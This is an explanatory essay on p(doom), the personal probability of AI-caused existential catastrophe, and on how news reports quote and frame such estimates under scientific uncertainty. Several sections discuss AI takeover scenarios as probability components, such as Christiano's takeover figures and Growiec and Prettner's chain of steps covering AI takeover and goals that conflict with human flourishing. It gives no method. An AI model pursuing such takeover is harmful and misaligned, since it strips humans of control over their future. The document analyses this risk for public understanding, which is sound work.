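# Scientific uncertainty and p(doom) estimates in news coverage of catastrophic AI risk

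## What p(doom) means and what it is to frame a risk as uncertain

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's own estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another loss from which humanity could never recover. The term was first used among AI researchers and on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. It reached newspapers in 2023, when several prominent computer scientists began to warn publicly of such a catastrophe. By the autumn of 2026 the term was "suddenly mainstream", as the economist and columnist Harford (2026) wrote in *The problem with P(doom)*. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had just posted that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%.

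Journalists who cover catastrophic AI risk often compare several people's p(doom) estimates, note that they differ widely, and report that experts disagree. The estimates usually do differ widely, but what readers can conclude from that depends on what each person meant by the number and what kind of issue the journalist has presented.

### A number for a belief

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes something, rather than a measured frequency. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* compares it to a guess about a sports match. A fan who gives a team a 20% chance of winning should be willing to bet against it at 4 to 1, risking four dollars to gain one, because the expected gain (0.8 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4). The fan can hold that view even if the two teams have never met. People disagree about whether the same practice makes sense for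 an event that has never happened.

The case for using numbers is that words conceal differences. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom), she said she was an optimist, but that her estimate was "more like 15%" than zero.

But a percentage is only as clear as the event it refers to, and the term p(doom) does not specify the outcome, the deadline, the conditions, or whose belief it is.

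Definitions of p(doom) differ most in which outcomes count as doom. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer for the news site Axios (Scribner, 2026), notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The mathematician Timothy Gowers says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he means only extinction by AI. According to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, many people who care chiefly about the long-term future would count it as an existential catastrophe if AI took power from humans, even if human welfare then rose rapidly. Two people can therefore give the same p(doom) even if one expects everybody to die and the other expects a slow loss of power in which nobody dies, as *Taboo P(doom)* describes.

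The word "catastrophe" is used even more loosely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" only for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and "existential" for harms that do not allow recovery. Many reporters use the two words interchangeably.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published estimates in 2023 that show how much a p(doom) figure depends on which outcomes count as doom. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks them into parts. He gave a 22% chance that AI takes over, including an 11% chance that most humans die because of a takeover. He added 9% for most humans dying in other ways around the arrival of powerful AI, for instance in a more destructive war, and 15% for humanity spoiling its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia. The chance that most humans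 die is then 11 + 9 = 20%. The chance that humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI is 22 + 9 + 15 = 46%. A reporter who asked for his p(doom) could therefore have printed 20%, 22% or 46% without misquoting him.

The deadline also changes the number. Someone who believes the risk is a constant 1% a year would put it at just under 10% over a decade and about 63% over a century. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) lists meanings that range from death within five or ten years to death within 80 to 200, and reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently sets no deadline. News coverage can also misstate a deadline. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a sceptical newsletter piece, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade" accurately but a few lines later gave his deadline as 2030, which cut ten years to about four.

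A conditional estimate is a probability that holds only if something else happens. The usual condition is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. If only AGI could bring about the catastrophe, then

chance of catastrophe = chance of AGI × chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives.

Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some date, and catastrophe a 20% chance if it does, has an overall estimate of 10%. That person could honestly answer "What is your p(doom)?" with either 20% or 10%. Estimates also depend on what people are assumed to do about the danger. Christiano put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15% overall, and at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it.

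One person may have two p(doom) estimates. King separates a speaker's "inside view", the number that follows from the speaker's own arguments, from the final number after allowing for the chance that those arguments are wrong and that people who disagree have a point. Published estimates also depend on who is asked, and they leave out people unwilling to publish a number. In the comments on *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, another forum post, a reader objected that people who use the expression, or who appear on AI safety podcasts, hold higher numbers than people who don't.

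"Experts" may mean machine-learning researchers, company executives, philosophers, or people who specialize in forecasting. These forecasters include superforecasters, generalists whom researchers select for their record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics. There is little evidence on whether their accuracy carries over to questions about AI many decades ahead.

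King concludes that people should drop the term and name the event they have in mind. *In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes that speakers mean different things by it, but argues that a startling number is a good way to start a conversation about the reasons behind it, which matter more than the number. That is a fair defence of using p(doom) in conversation, where the other person can ask what it means, but a newspaper reader can't ask.

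### Five answers, six headlines

Even when experts all answer the same question, a journalist still has to summarize their answers. Suppose five imaginary experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 60%. The median, which is the middle answer when they are listed in order, is 5%. The mean, or ordinary average, is 76 ÷ 5 = 15.2%. The range is 0 to 60%. Every headline below is true of these five people.

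| Headline | What the writer did |
|---|---|
| Experts put risk of AI catastrophe at 5% | Took the median |
| Experts see 15% risk of AI catastrophe on average | Took the mean |
| Estimates of AI doom run from zero to 60% | Took the range |
| Two in five experts see at least a 10% risk | Counted answers of 10% or more |
| Four in five experts think AI catastrophe unlikely | Counted answers below 50% |
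| Four in five experts say AI could end in catastrophe | Counted answers above zero |

The last two headlines give readers opposite impressions, even though three of the five experts (those who answered 1, 5 and 10%) are in both majorities. The mean is three times the median because one person answered 60%. If that person had answered 99%, the mean would rise to 23% and the median would stay the same.

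A median estimate of 5% means that the middle expert puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5%, so it is false to report that "five percent of experts expect an AI catastrophe." Of the five experts, one, or 20%, thinks catastrophe is more likely than not.

Leaving out a condition is similarly misleading. Suppose the five had been answering a question that began "if AGI arrives by 2100", and each thought that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by then and that catastrophe was impossible without it. Their overall estimates would then be 0, 0.5, 2.5, 5 and 30%. A writer who left out the "if" would report twice those figures.

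### Frames

Choosing among those headlines is a small act of framing. A frame is the selection and emphasis in a news report that shows readers what kind of issue it covers. The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet calls frames "interpretive storylines" that suggest why something might be a problem, who or what might be responsible, and what should be done. Nisbet (2009) argues in *Communicating Climate Change* that framing is unavoidable because anyone who communicates has to give some considerations more weight than others. Even a perfectly accurate report has a frame, so the term does not imply criticism.

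Certain frames recur whenever science becomes a public issue. The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani identified an early set in the debate over nuclear energy, and later researchers extended it to biotechnology and climate. Nisbet and Scheufele's *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues* lists social progress, economic development, morality, public accountability and several others, including "scientific/technical uncertainty". It defines this frame as a matter of "expert understanding; what is known and unknown; invoking or undermining consensus", along with appeals to sound science or peer review.

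The phrase "invoking or undermining" means that a writer who reports that hundreds of scientists have signed a warning is using this frame, and so is a writer who reports that scientists are split. Both assume that the issue depends on what experts know. Nisbet is explicit that a frame is not a position, and that any frame can include arguments for, against and neutral.

Hubinger's 10% could have gone into a different frame. In the public accountability frame, the story is about why a company is building something its own staff think might kill everyone, and who has the power to stop it. In the frame Nisbet and Scheufele call "Pandora's box", the story is about a technology slipping out of control, with either a call for precaution or resignation that it is too late. Reporters mix these frames. Scribner's headline and his account of rogue systems fit Pandora's box, but under the label "Reality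 check" he moves into the uncertainty frame and discusses whether anyone can calculate the odds.

### Kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertain" can describe several states of knowledge. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) sorts the ways writers present uncertainty into four kinds, and Scribner's article has material for all four.

Consensus uncertainty is disagreement among experts or within the evidence. Scribner, for example, wrote that the chances "really depend on who you ask", then cited one scientist who put them at 99.99% and another who thought a nuclear holocaust far more likely. Technical uncertainty is a stated probability or range, as in "Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk at 10% to 20%", an estimate from a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI. Deficient uncertainty, as Gustafson and Rice call it, is a known gap in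 knowledge, as in "There is no scientific way to determine the odds." They use "scientific uncertainty" narrowly, to mean that all research is provisional, however solid. A reporter might write, "On present evidence today's AI systems cannot escape human control, though later findings may change that assessment."

P(doom) is hard to classify as technical uncertainty. It has the same form, but Gustafson and Rice trace technical uncertainty to measurement error, approximations in models and statistical assumptions, and a personal estimate may rest on none of these. Hinton told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". His own "10% to 20%" can be mistaken for a margin of error like a poll's. A range across people is even more misleading, because "between zero and 60%" reads like one imprecise measurement although it reflects disagreement among five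 people.

Another review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, distinguishes direct uncertainty, which concerns the fact or number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the underlying evidence. A bare p(doom) expresses only direct uncertainty. If one person says 10% after years of work on the problem and another says 10% after a moment's thought, their estimates look identical in print.

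*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) divides uncertainty into three kinds instead of four. Both classifications separate expert disagreement from numerical ranges, which is sensible because experiments suggest that readers do not react to all kinds of uncertainty alike.

### What "experts disagree" can mean

Disagreement is also the kind of uncertainty that journalists can most easily manufacture. They can do so through false balance, which means giving opposed views equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided. Nisbet gives the example of climate reporters who gave contrarians the same standing as mainstream scientists, which left the false impression that experts agreed on little about the causes of warming.

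Judging a story to be falsely balanced requires knowing which way expert opinion leans and how far. This is well established for the causes of climate change but much less clear for AI catastrophe, so critics can accuse reporters of giving too much weight either to a fringe fear or to a fringe denial. Reporters can also mislead by presenting only the extremes. A reporter who interviews only the experts at 0 and 60% in the imaginary panel includes both sides but leaves out the three people in between, including the one with the median estimate.

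So "experts disagree", even when true, can give readers either of two quite different ideas. One is that serious estimates vary widely. On the imaginary panel, three of five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more, and the disagreement is about how large the danger is. The other is that because specialists can't settle the matter, no estimate deserves attention and the subject can wait. The central question about this coverage is when the phrase conveys the first idea and when it conveys the second.

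*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, criticizes the argument that because nobody can predict anything about AI, it will be fine. Alexander was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that no one foresaw what the printing press would do, that existential risk from AI is a "distant possibility" like every other imagined future, and that society should press ahead. Alexander replied that if an alien starship were on its way to Earth, nobody would treat their ignorance of what it would do as a reason to relax. His summary of Cowen's argument is uncharitable, since Cowen's stated worry was that long chains of argument create an illusion of predictability, and that stories of destruction are easier to tell than stories of things holding together. That worry is a reason to distrust a confident p(doom) of 90%, but it doesn't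 justify one near zero. A reader who takes "experts disagree" to mean "probably nothing" is making the inference that Alexander objects to.

Risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2017) writes in *Expert Disagreement* that experts who cannot credibly claim consensus should acknowledge the uncertainty instead of settling into a routine of "dueling Ph.D.s".

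## Whether a probability of human extinction can be estimated at all

Experts who admit their uncertainty, as Sandman advises, can still give a probability, but some critics think they shouldn't, at least for human extinction. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this case in most detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that these estimates mislead people, who tend to trust a risk with a number attached more than one described in words. Anybody would ask for evidence if someone announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, but Narayanan and Kapoor think people have forgotten to ask when the subject is AI.

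They accept that a person can give a probability for a one-off event, and they don't object to academics or companies making such forecasts. They are concerned about governments limiting people's freedom, for instance by restricting the open release of AI models, on the basis of a probability that nobody can justify to the people affected.

### Frequencies, models and judgement

In their account, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past frequencies, a model of how the event would happen, or judgement.

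Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called the reference class. Choosing a different but equally sensible group might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Extinction by AI has no such record. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is relevant to whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. They admit that the relevance of a reference class is a matter of degree. Philip Tetlock, a leading researcher on forecasting, argues that even the collapse of the Soviet Union had useful precedents.

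A commenter on *AI might kill everyone*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, noted that mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction in any ten-year period. The post put the probability of doom at a few percent and mentioned a philosopher who put it at about 30%. The mammal figure is based on real data, but none of those species had built machines more intelligent than themselves, so it can't show that the higher estimates are wrong. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far doesn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that there have been too few deaths to establish a reliable trend, and that a trend would describe current systems rather than the future ones people fear.

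A good model can make it possible to estimate a probability without a record of past cases. In a story that Narayanan and Kapoor retell, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect on a stakeout at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon, one by one, for a hidden jewel. Among existential risks, asteroid impact comes closest to having such a model. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable physical model for AI. Some researchers estimate the computing power that AGI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, but that assumption is much less secure than the physics of asteroid impacts, and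 it has no bearing on loss of control.

One reader of the essay also pointed out that an astronomer can calculate the risk from asteroids if nobody does anything about them, but it is hard to say what "if nobody does anything" would mean for AI. AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They looked at the reasons forecasters gave in a large 2022 tournament on existential risk and found speculation instead of models. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. The estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster differed by at least a factor of 100.

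The conclusion that the forecasters' hunches are no more credible than anyone else's goes further than the evidence supports. The forecasters had no model of the whole path to extinction, but someone who knows how companies train and test AI may still judge parts of that path better than someone who doesn't.

### Why track records don't settle it

People often trust a forecaster who has a good record but can't explain a judgement. According to Harford, Tetlock builds such records by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is the death of all humans. Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast, and survival to the deadline would hardly count against a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance, because that forecast implied survival was likely. Forecasts of smaller AI disasters,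 which Harford also discusses, are easier to score.

Waiting also leaves less time to act. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI researcher Irving (2026) argues that the answers may come too late, and estimates about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy on rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. The first forecaster is better, but their scores differ so little that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the difference, or a trillion under another common scoring rule. They conclude that a habit of exaggerating rare risks is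 impossible to detect.

But their result depends on the mix of questions. The true probabilities in their example are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so only one question in a hundred involves a rare event. Suppose someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened. If 1% was right every time, the probability of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore expose a habit of exaggerating rare risks. But they couldn't show whether the same person exaggerates the risk of extinction by AI, which may be unlike all 300.

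Narayanan and Kapoor suspect most published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting, and a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment among AI safety researchers. They say there are also reasons to expect underestimates, but leave them out because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That may be fair in an argument about policy, but a journalist who wants to know which way the estimates err needs both sets of reasons.

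### Hunches and their uses

Shendruk makes a similar argument for general readers, and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts are based on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash on a century of aviation data, but a p(doom) isn't based on any measurement. She argues that averaging many experts' answers doesn't help, because it only combines many baseless numbers into one. She also argues that people believe the figure because of who said it.

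Gold (2026) makes the same complaint about Hubinger's 10% in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. Gold, a software engineer, thinks most non-technical people, including journalists, assume that a figure from someone with Hubinger's job title is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinctions by AI.

Shendruk is right that p(doom) isn't a statistic, and a headline that presents it as one is wrong. She also calls it meaningless, but that doesn't follow. Someone who says 10% tells readers that they expect humanity to survive but think the danger is far greater than that of boarding a plane. Her point that religions have predicted the end for thousands of years and always been wrong is weaker still, because people could only ever look back on failed predictions of extinction, however dangerous the world was.

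Harford asks what the forecasts are for. Some are small talk, and others are bids for attention or reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising the forecasts that had come true. Some forecasters do want to help people make decisions, but even an accurate number may not be enough. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They might have got the total exactly right, but they hadn't thought about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. A government could likewise know the true p(doom) and still not know which AI systems to regulate.

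### Deciding without a reliable number

People often have to make decisions about unique events. A government that fears an invasion can't measure its probability through repeated trials, but it has to decide how many troops to move, and that depends on how likely it thinks an invasion is. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman (2024) argued that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for public policy too. She discloses that she works for Metaculus, a forecasting website, and treats forecasts as a supplement to scenario planning and as a way to find out who predicts AI progress accurately. Forecasts provide that second benefit only when people can check them, which they can't do for forecasts of extinction.

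A government can't avoid the question by refusing to give a number, either. If it spends nothing on preventing extinction by AI, it is acting as if the risk were too small, or prevention too hopeless, to be worth the money. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) argues that colleagues who confidently dismiss the danger either are sure the risk is negligible or think people should ignore a risk that is not negligible. He finds both positions unreasonable.

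Gowers agreed to advise the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute even though he didn't know how worried he ought to be. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million (0.001 × 8.2 billion people). This calculation doesn't require an estimate of p(doom), because the answer is the same whether the risk falls from 50% to 49.9% or from 1% to 0.9%. But the size of the reduction is also a guess, and a reduction of one in a billion would save only about eight lives on average.

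Gowers spends more effort on the arguments than on the probability. He sorts them into layers. The bottom layer contains the objections people think of when they first hear about the risk, the next contains the usual answers, and the one above that contains replies to those answers. He now puts his own earlier arguments against the risk in the bottom layer, including the argument that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He doesn't claim to know how large the risk is, only that people who dismiss it for a bottom-layer reason need a reply to the usual answers. Journalists could apply the same test when they choose whom to quote, because readers learn more from experts who have dealt with each other's best points.

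Narayanan and Kapoor worry about calculations like Gowers's, which they compare to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, preventing it takes priority over everything else, however unlikely it is. Even a 1% risk to billions of lives could then seem to justify stopping AI development, but they think stopping it on so little evidence would be very unwise.

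In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to the harms of today's AI. Price argues that anyone who wants to set aside so large a harm needs a very strong case. Similarly, courts require the prosecution to prove much more than the defence because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

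Price compares AI to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in 1986. The day before, engineers had warned that the cold made a launch too dangerous because of the seals in the booster rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, so Price thinks the lack of objective probabilities for AI differs only in degree. He concedes that the Challenger engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, whereas AI experts have a much less direct link to a future AGI. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten the species.

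One objection to Price's rule is that it would forbid almost anything, since people can always imagine a big enough disaster. He answers that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are "very far from tiny". But Narayanan and Kapoor consider those estimates worthless, so his answer shouldn't persuade them. Price has a better reply to people who call the estimates guesses and conclude that the risk is negligible. If nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, nobody can show that the risk is below 1 in 10 million.

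Price wants strong evidence before anyone dismisses the risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor want it before a government restricts AI. A government could meet both demands by paying for research and adopting policies that would be useful even if the risk is negligible, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The two sides disagree about expensive measures such as a halt to development. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, and one reader asked how they could know that if forecasts are so unreliable.

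### A chain of guesses

A p(doom) is easier to examine when its owner breaks it into steps. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities:

- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a set period.
- p₂ is the chance that this AI, if it arrives, takes over the most important decisions.
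- p₃ is the chance that an AI that takes over has goals that conflict with human flourishing.
- p₄ is the chance that an AI whose goals are good at first can't correct them when something goes wrong later.

They combine these into

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

The part before the plus sign covers an AI with bad goals from the start, and the rest covers one that goes wrong later. Doom here includes both extinction and the permanent loss of human power.

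Suppose five people accept this formula, and each person uses a single probability for all four steps. For the person who says 15%, the sum is 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.6%.

| Probability given to each step | p(doom) |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 2.7% |
| 35% | 7.1% |
| 45% | 14% |
| 55% | 24% |

People in adjacent rows of this table differ by only ten percentage points on each step, and neither could easily prove the other wrong. Yet the person who says 35% for each step has a p(doom) more than twice that of the person who says 25%, and p(doom) rises almost fortyfold from the top row to the bottom. A reporter who saw only the right-hand column might think these people had completely different ideas about AI.

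Similar totals can also come from different beliefs. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, every step has a probability of 50%, which gives 19%. In another, transformative AI is certain to arrive, takeover and bad goals each have a 30% chance, and failure to correct good goals has a 50% chance, which gives 20%. If transformative AI arrived tomorrow, someone with the first set of beliefs would have to double their p(doom), while someone with the second would have no reason to change it. Growiec and Prettner chose these values to match published p(doom) estimates. They found no expert estimates of the separate steps, and they warn readers not to attribute the values to anyone.

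Knowing nothing about the risk doesn't lead to any particular probability of doom. The "Radically Agnostic" scenario assigns 50% to every step, but a person who knew nothing could just as well give 50% to doom as a whole, or split the path into ten steps that all have to happen, give each 50%, and get 0.5¹⁰, about 0.1%.

The estimate also depends on which steps are included. Leaving out the possibility that AI goes wrong later would lower Growiec and Prettner's agnostic figure from 19% to 12.5%. They also assume that bad goals always lead to doom once AI has taken over, and anyone who doubts this should get a lower total.

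*My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, another forum post, gives the result of such a chain to two decimal places. The last digit is meaningful only if a step with a probability of 50% is right to within about 0.03 percentage points. Estimates like these justify one significant figure at most.

Averages can mislead too. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a contest on AI forecasts, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but warns against relying on the mean when the uncertainty in a chain spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 5. The average is about 2%, although this person thinks the risk is either much lower or much higher than that.

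The table gives no reason to think that the risk is small. The formula is as consistent with 15% as with 55%, and only evidence about the steps could favour one over the other. Growiec and Prettner decline to predict p(doom). They instead ask how much a government acting for all of humanity should pay to reduce it, and find that large spending on AI safety is worthwhile even if the risk is low.

### Chance and ignorance

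In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for a Georgetown University research centre, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. He imagines a die with one starred side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. Only one side is certain to have a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three known sides has a star.

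The same 25% p(doom) can therefore come from very different states of knowledge. One expert may think the evidence is complete, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and three quarters pointing against it. Another may assign 0.1% to evidence for catastrophe, 0.3% to evidence against it, and 99.6% to ignorance. Lohn calculates probability from the evidence alone, so the second expert's p(doom) is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), which is also 25%. Two experts could also agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe but have p(doom) estimates of 0.1% and 25%, if they disagreed about the evidence against it and about how much is unknown.

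Lohn admits that these numbers are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that the methods for combining several experts' answers can give strange results. His advice to policymakers doesn't depend on the mathematics. He suggests that when they ask experts for a probability, they also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Reporters could ask the same two questions.

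## Personal estimates and how news reports quote them

Reporters have mostly asked for a single number. Before 2023, p(doom) was a question AI researchers asked one another, often half-jokingly. In July 2023, Fast Company magazine offered to show readers how to calculate their own score, and ABC News in Australia ran a story headlined "It started as a dark in-joke". In December, the New York Times published *Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric*, in which the technology columnist Kevin Roose called p(doom) a "morbid new statistic", a phrase Shendruk quotes.

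News reports continued to describe personal estimates in the vocabulary of measurement. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that leading researchers "routinely debate and calculate" the risk of extinction, then cited Hinton, who says he is guessing.

### Hinton's 10 to 20%

Hinton's figures have stayed between 10% and 20% in most of his recent interviews, but the event they refer to has changed. The table draws on two reports in the business magazine Fortune (2025), Digital Watch's record of a public conversation (*Are we creating alien beings?*), and 凤凰网's Chinese account of his BBC interview (*“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听*, 2026).

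| When he spoke | Chance | Of what | By when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over | No date | Fortune |
| June 2025 | 10–20% | AI displaces humans and wipes them out | No date | Fortune |
| July 2025 | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | Within 20 years | Digital Watch |
| September 2026 | 10% | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | 凤凰网 |

Hinton may think that a takeover would nearly always end in extinction, in which case the first two rows agree, or he may not be choosing his words that carefully. The reports don't make clear which. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, Rogelberg (2026) notes that the 10% to 20% applies once somebody has developed superintelligence, a condition that most reporters leave out.

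He also repeatedly tells interviewers not to take the number too seriously. He called it a "wild guess" in April 2025 and a gut feeling in July, and in August 2026 he gave CNN both the number and the warning in one interview. In September he told the BBC that 10% seemed reasonable and that saying 1% would be silly, but that nobody knew how to estimate the risk.

Reporters sometimes keep the warning, as Scribner did by putting it directly under the number. Fortune's August 2025 report left it out of the sentence that gave the figure, and Axios shortened everything to "a 10%–20% chance that AI causes human extinction". The writer of the Chinese article began by saying that the probability was hard to estimate, but the headline kept only the 10% chance of wiping out humanity and the assurance that this was no exaggeration. The writer also misattributed Hubinger's estimate to Jacob Coxon, a researcher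 who had just resigned from Anthropic.

Someone can admit that an estimate is a gut feeling without withdrawing it. Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science", and Hinton more or less agreed. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reply that he was pointing to a serious risk and wasn't predicting anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. Most people wouldn't board at 1% either, so his argument can hold even if the estimate is far off, whereas a headline that gives only the estimate would then be wrong.

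### Amodei's 25%

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The phrase gives no time frame, and it could cover outcomes other than human extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship. The probability of a very bad outcome can be much higher than the probability of extinction, as it was in Christiano's breakdown.

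A year later, Axios quoted Amodei's phrase accurately, but in a passage meant to show that Hubinger's view on extinction was nothing new. The quotation came straight after Hinton's "human extinction" and a sentence in which Elon Musk "put the risk as high as 20%", so a reader would naturally take Amodei's 25% as the highest of three extinction estimates. Scribner's "catastrophic outcome" is closer to what Amodei said. Shendruk defined p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and then listed Amodei at 10–25% in the table below.

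That range is older than the 25%, and its origin is harder to find. *P(doom)*, a June 2025 copy of Wikipedia's article on the term, cites Roose's article and an October 2023 post by the podcaster Liron Shapira, who wrote, "Dario Amodei's P(doom) is 10–25%". Crouse (2025), in *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction*, credited the range to "an interview with podcaster Liron Shapira". But the reference is to a post about Amodei, and readers can't tell from the sentence cited which outcome Amodei meant.

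### Musk, LeCun, Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky

Musk's number comes from 2024, when Business Insider reported him as saying that there could be a 20% chance of AI destroying humanity, but that people should build it anyway. Crouse repeated the estimate but left out Musk's conclusion. The Wikipedia table cites the same story for "c. 10–30%". None of these reports gives a time frame. Musk's and Hinton's figures may not be independent, since Hinton told CBS that he was in "the unfortunate position" of agreeing with Musk.

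Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, appears in the same table at less than 0.01%. The accompanying note quotes a comparison rather than a percentage: "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". By 2026 he was comparing AI to nuclear war and saying that every guess was a wild one. Scribner reported that comparison without inventing a number for it, which seems right given that LeCun thinks the numbers are worthless.

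Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, is at the high end of the range. The June 2025 table listed him at 99.9% within the next hundred years. Scribner gave his estimate as 99.99%, with no deadline. Yampolskiy wrote in a March 2024 post, "I am at 99.999999%". These figures imply survival chances of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, so the first chance is 100,000 times the last. It is hard to imagine what evidence could justify one of them over the others. The extra nines are emphasis, and a reader loses little by replacing all three figures with "almost certain".

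The estimate from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the clearest case of a missing condition. Tables usually list it as more than 95%. The research group AI Impacts traces his view to a 2022 essay and records it as a probability of about 1 that AGI kills "literally everyone", but this applies only if somebody builds AGI. In Shendruk's table, the condition appears in the column beside the number, in the title of Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If he thought there was a 30% chance that governments would stop anyone from building it, his overall estimate would be about 70%.

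### Where the tables get their numbers

Journalists on a deadline rarely find all these interviews themselves. Scribner's statement that the chances depend on "who you ask" links to the *List of p(doom) values* from PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt development of the most powerful AI. The list links each percentage to a source, includes LeCun, and carries a warning that people define doom differently and often give no time frame.

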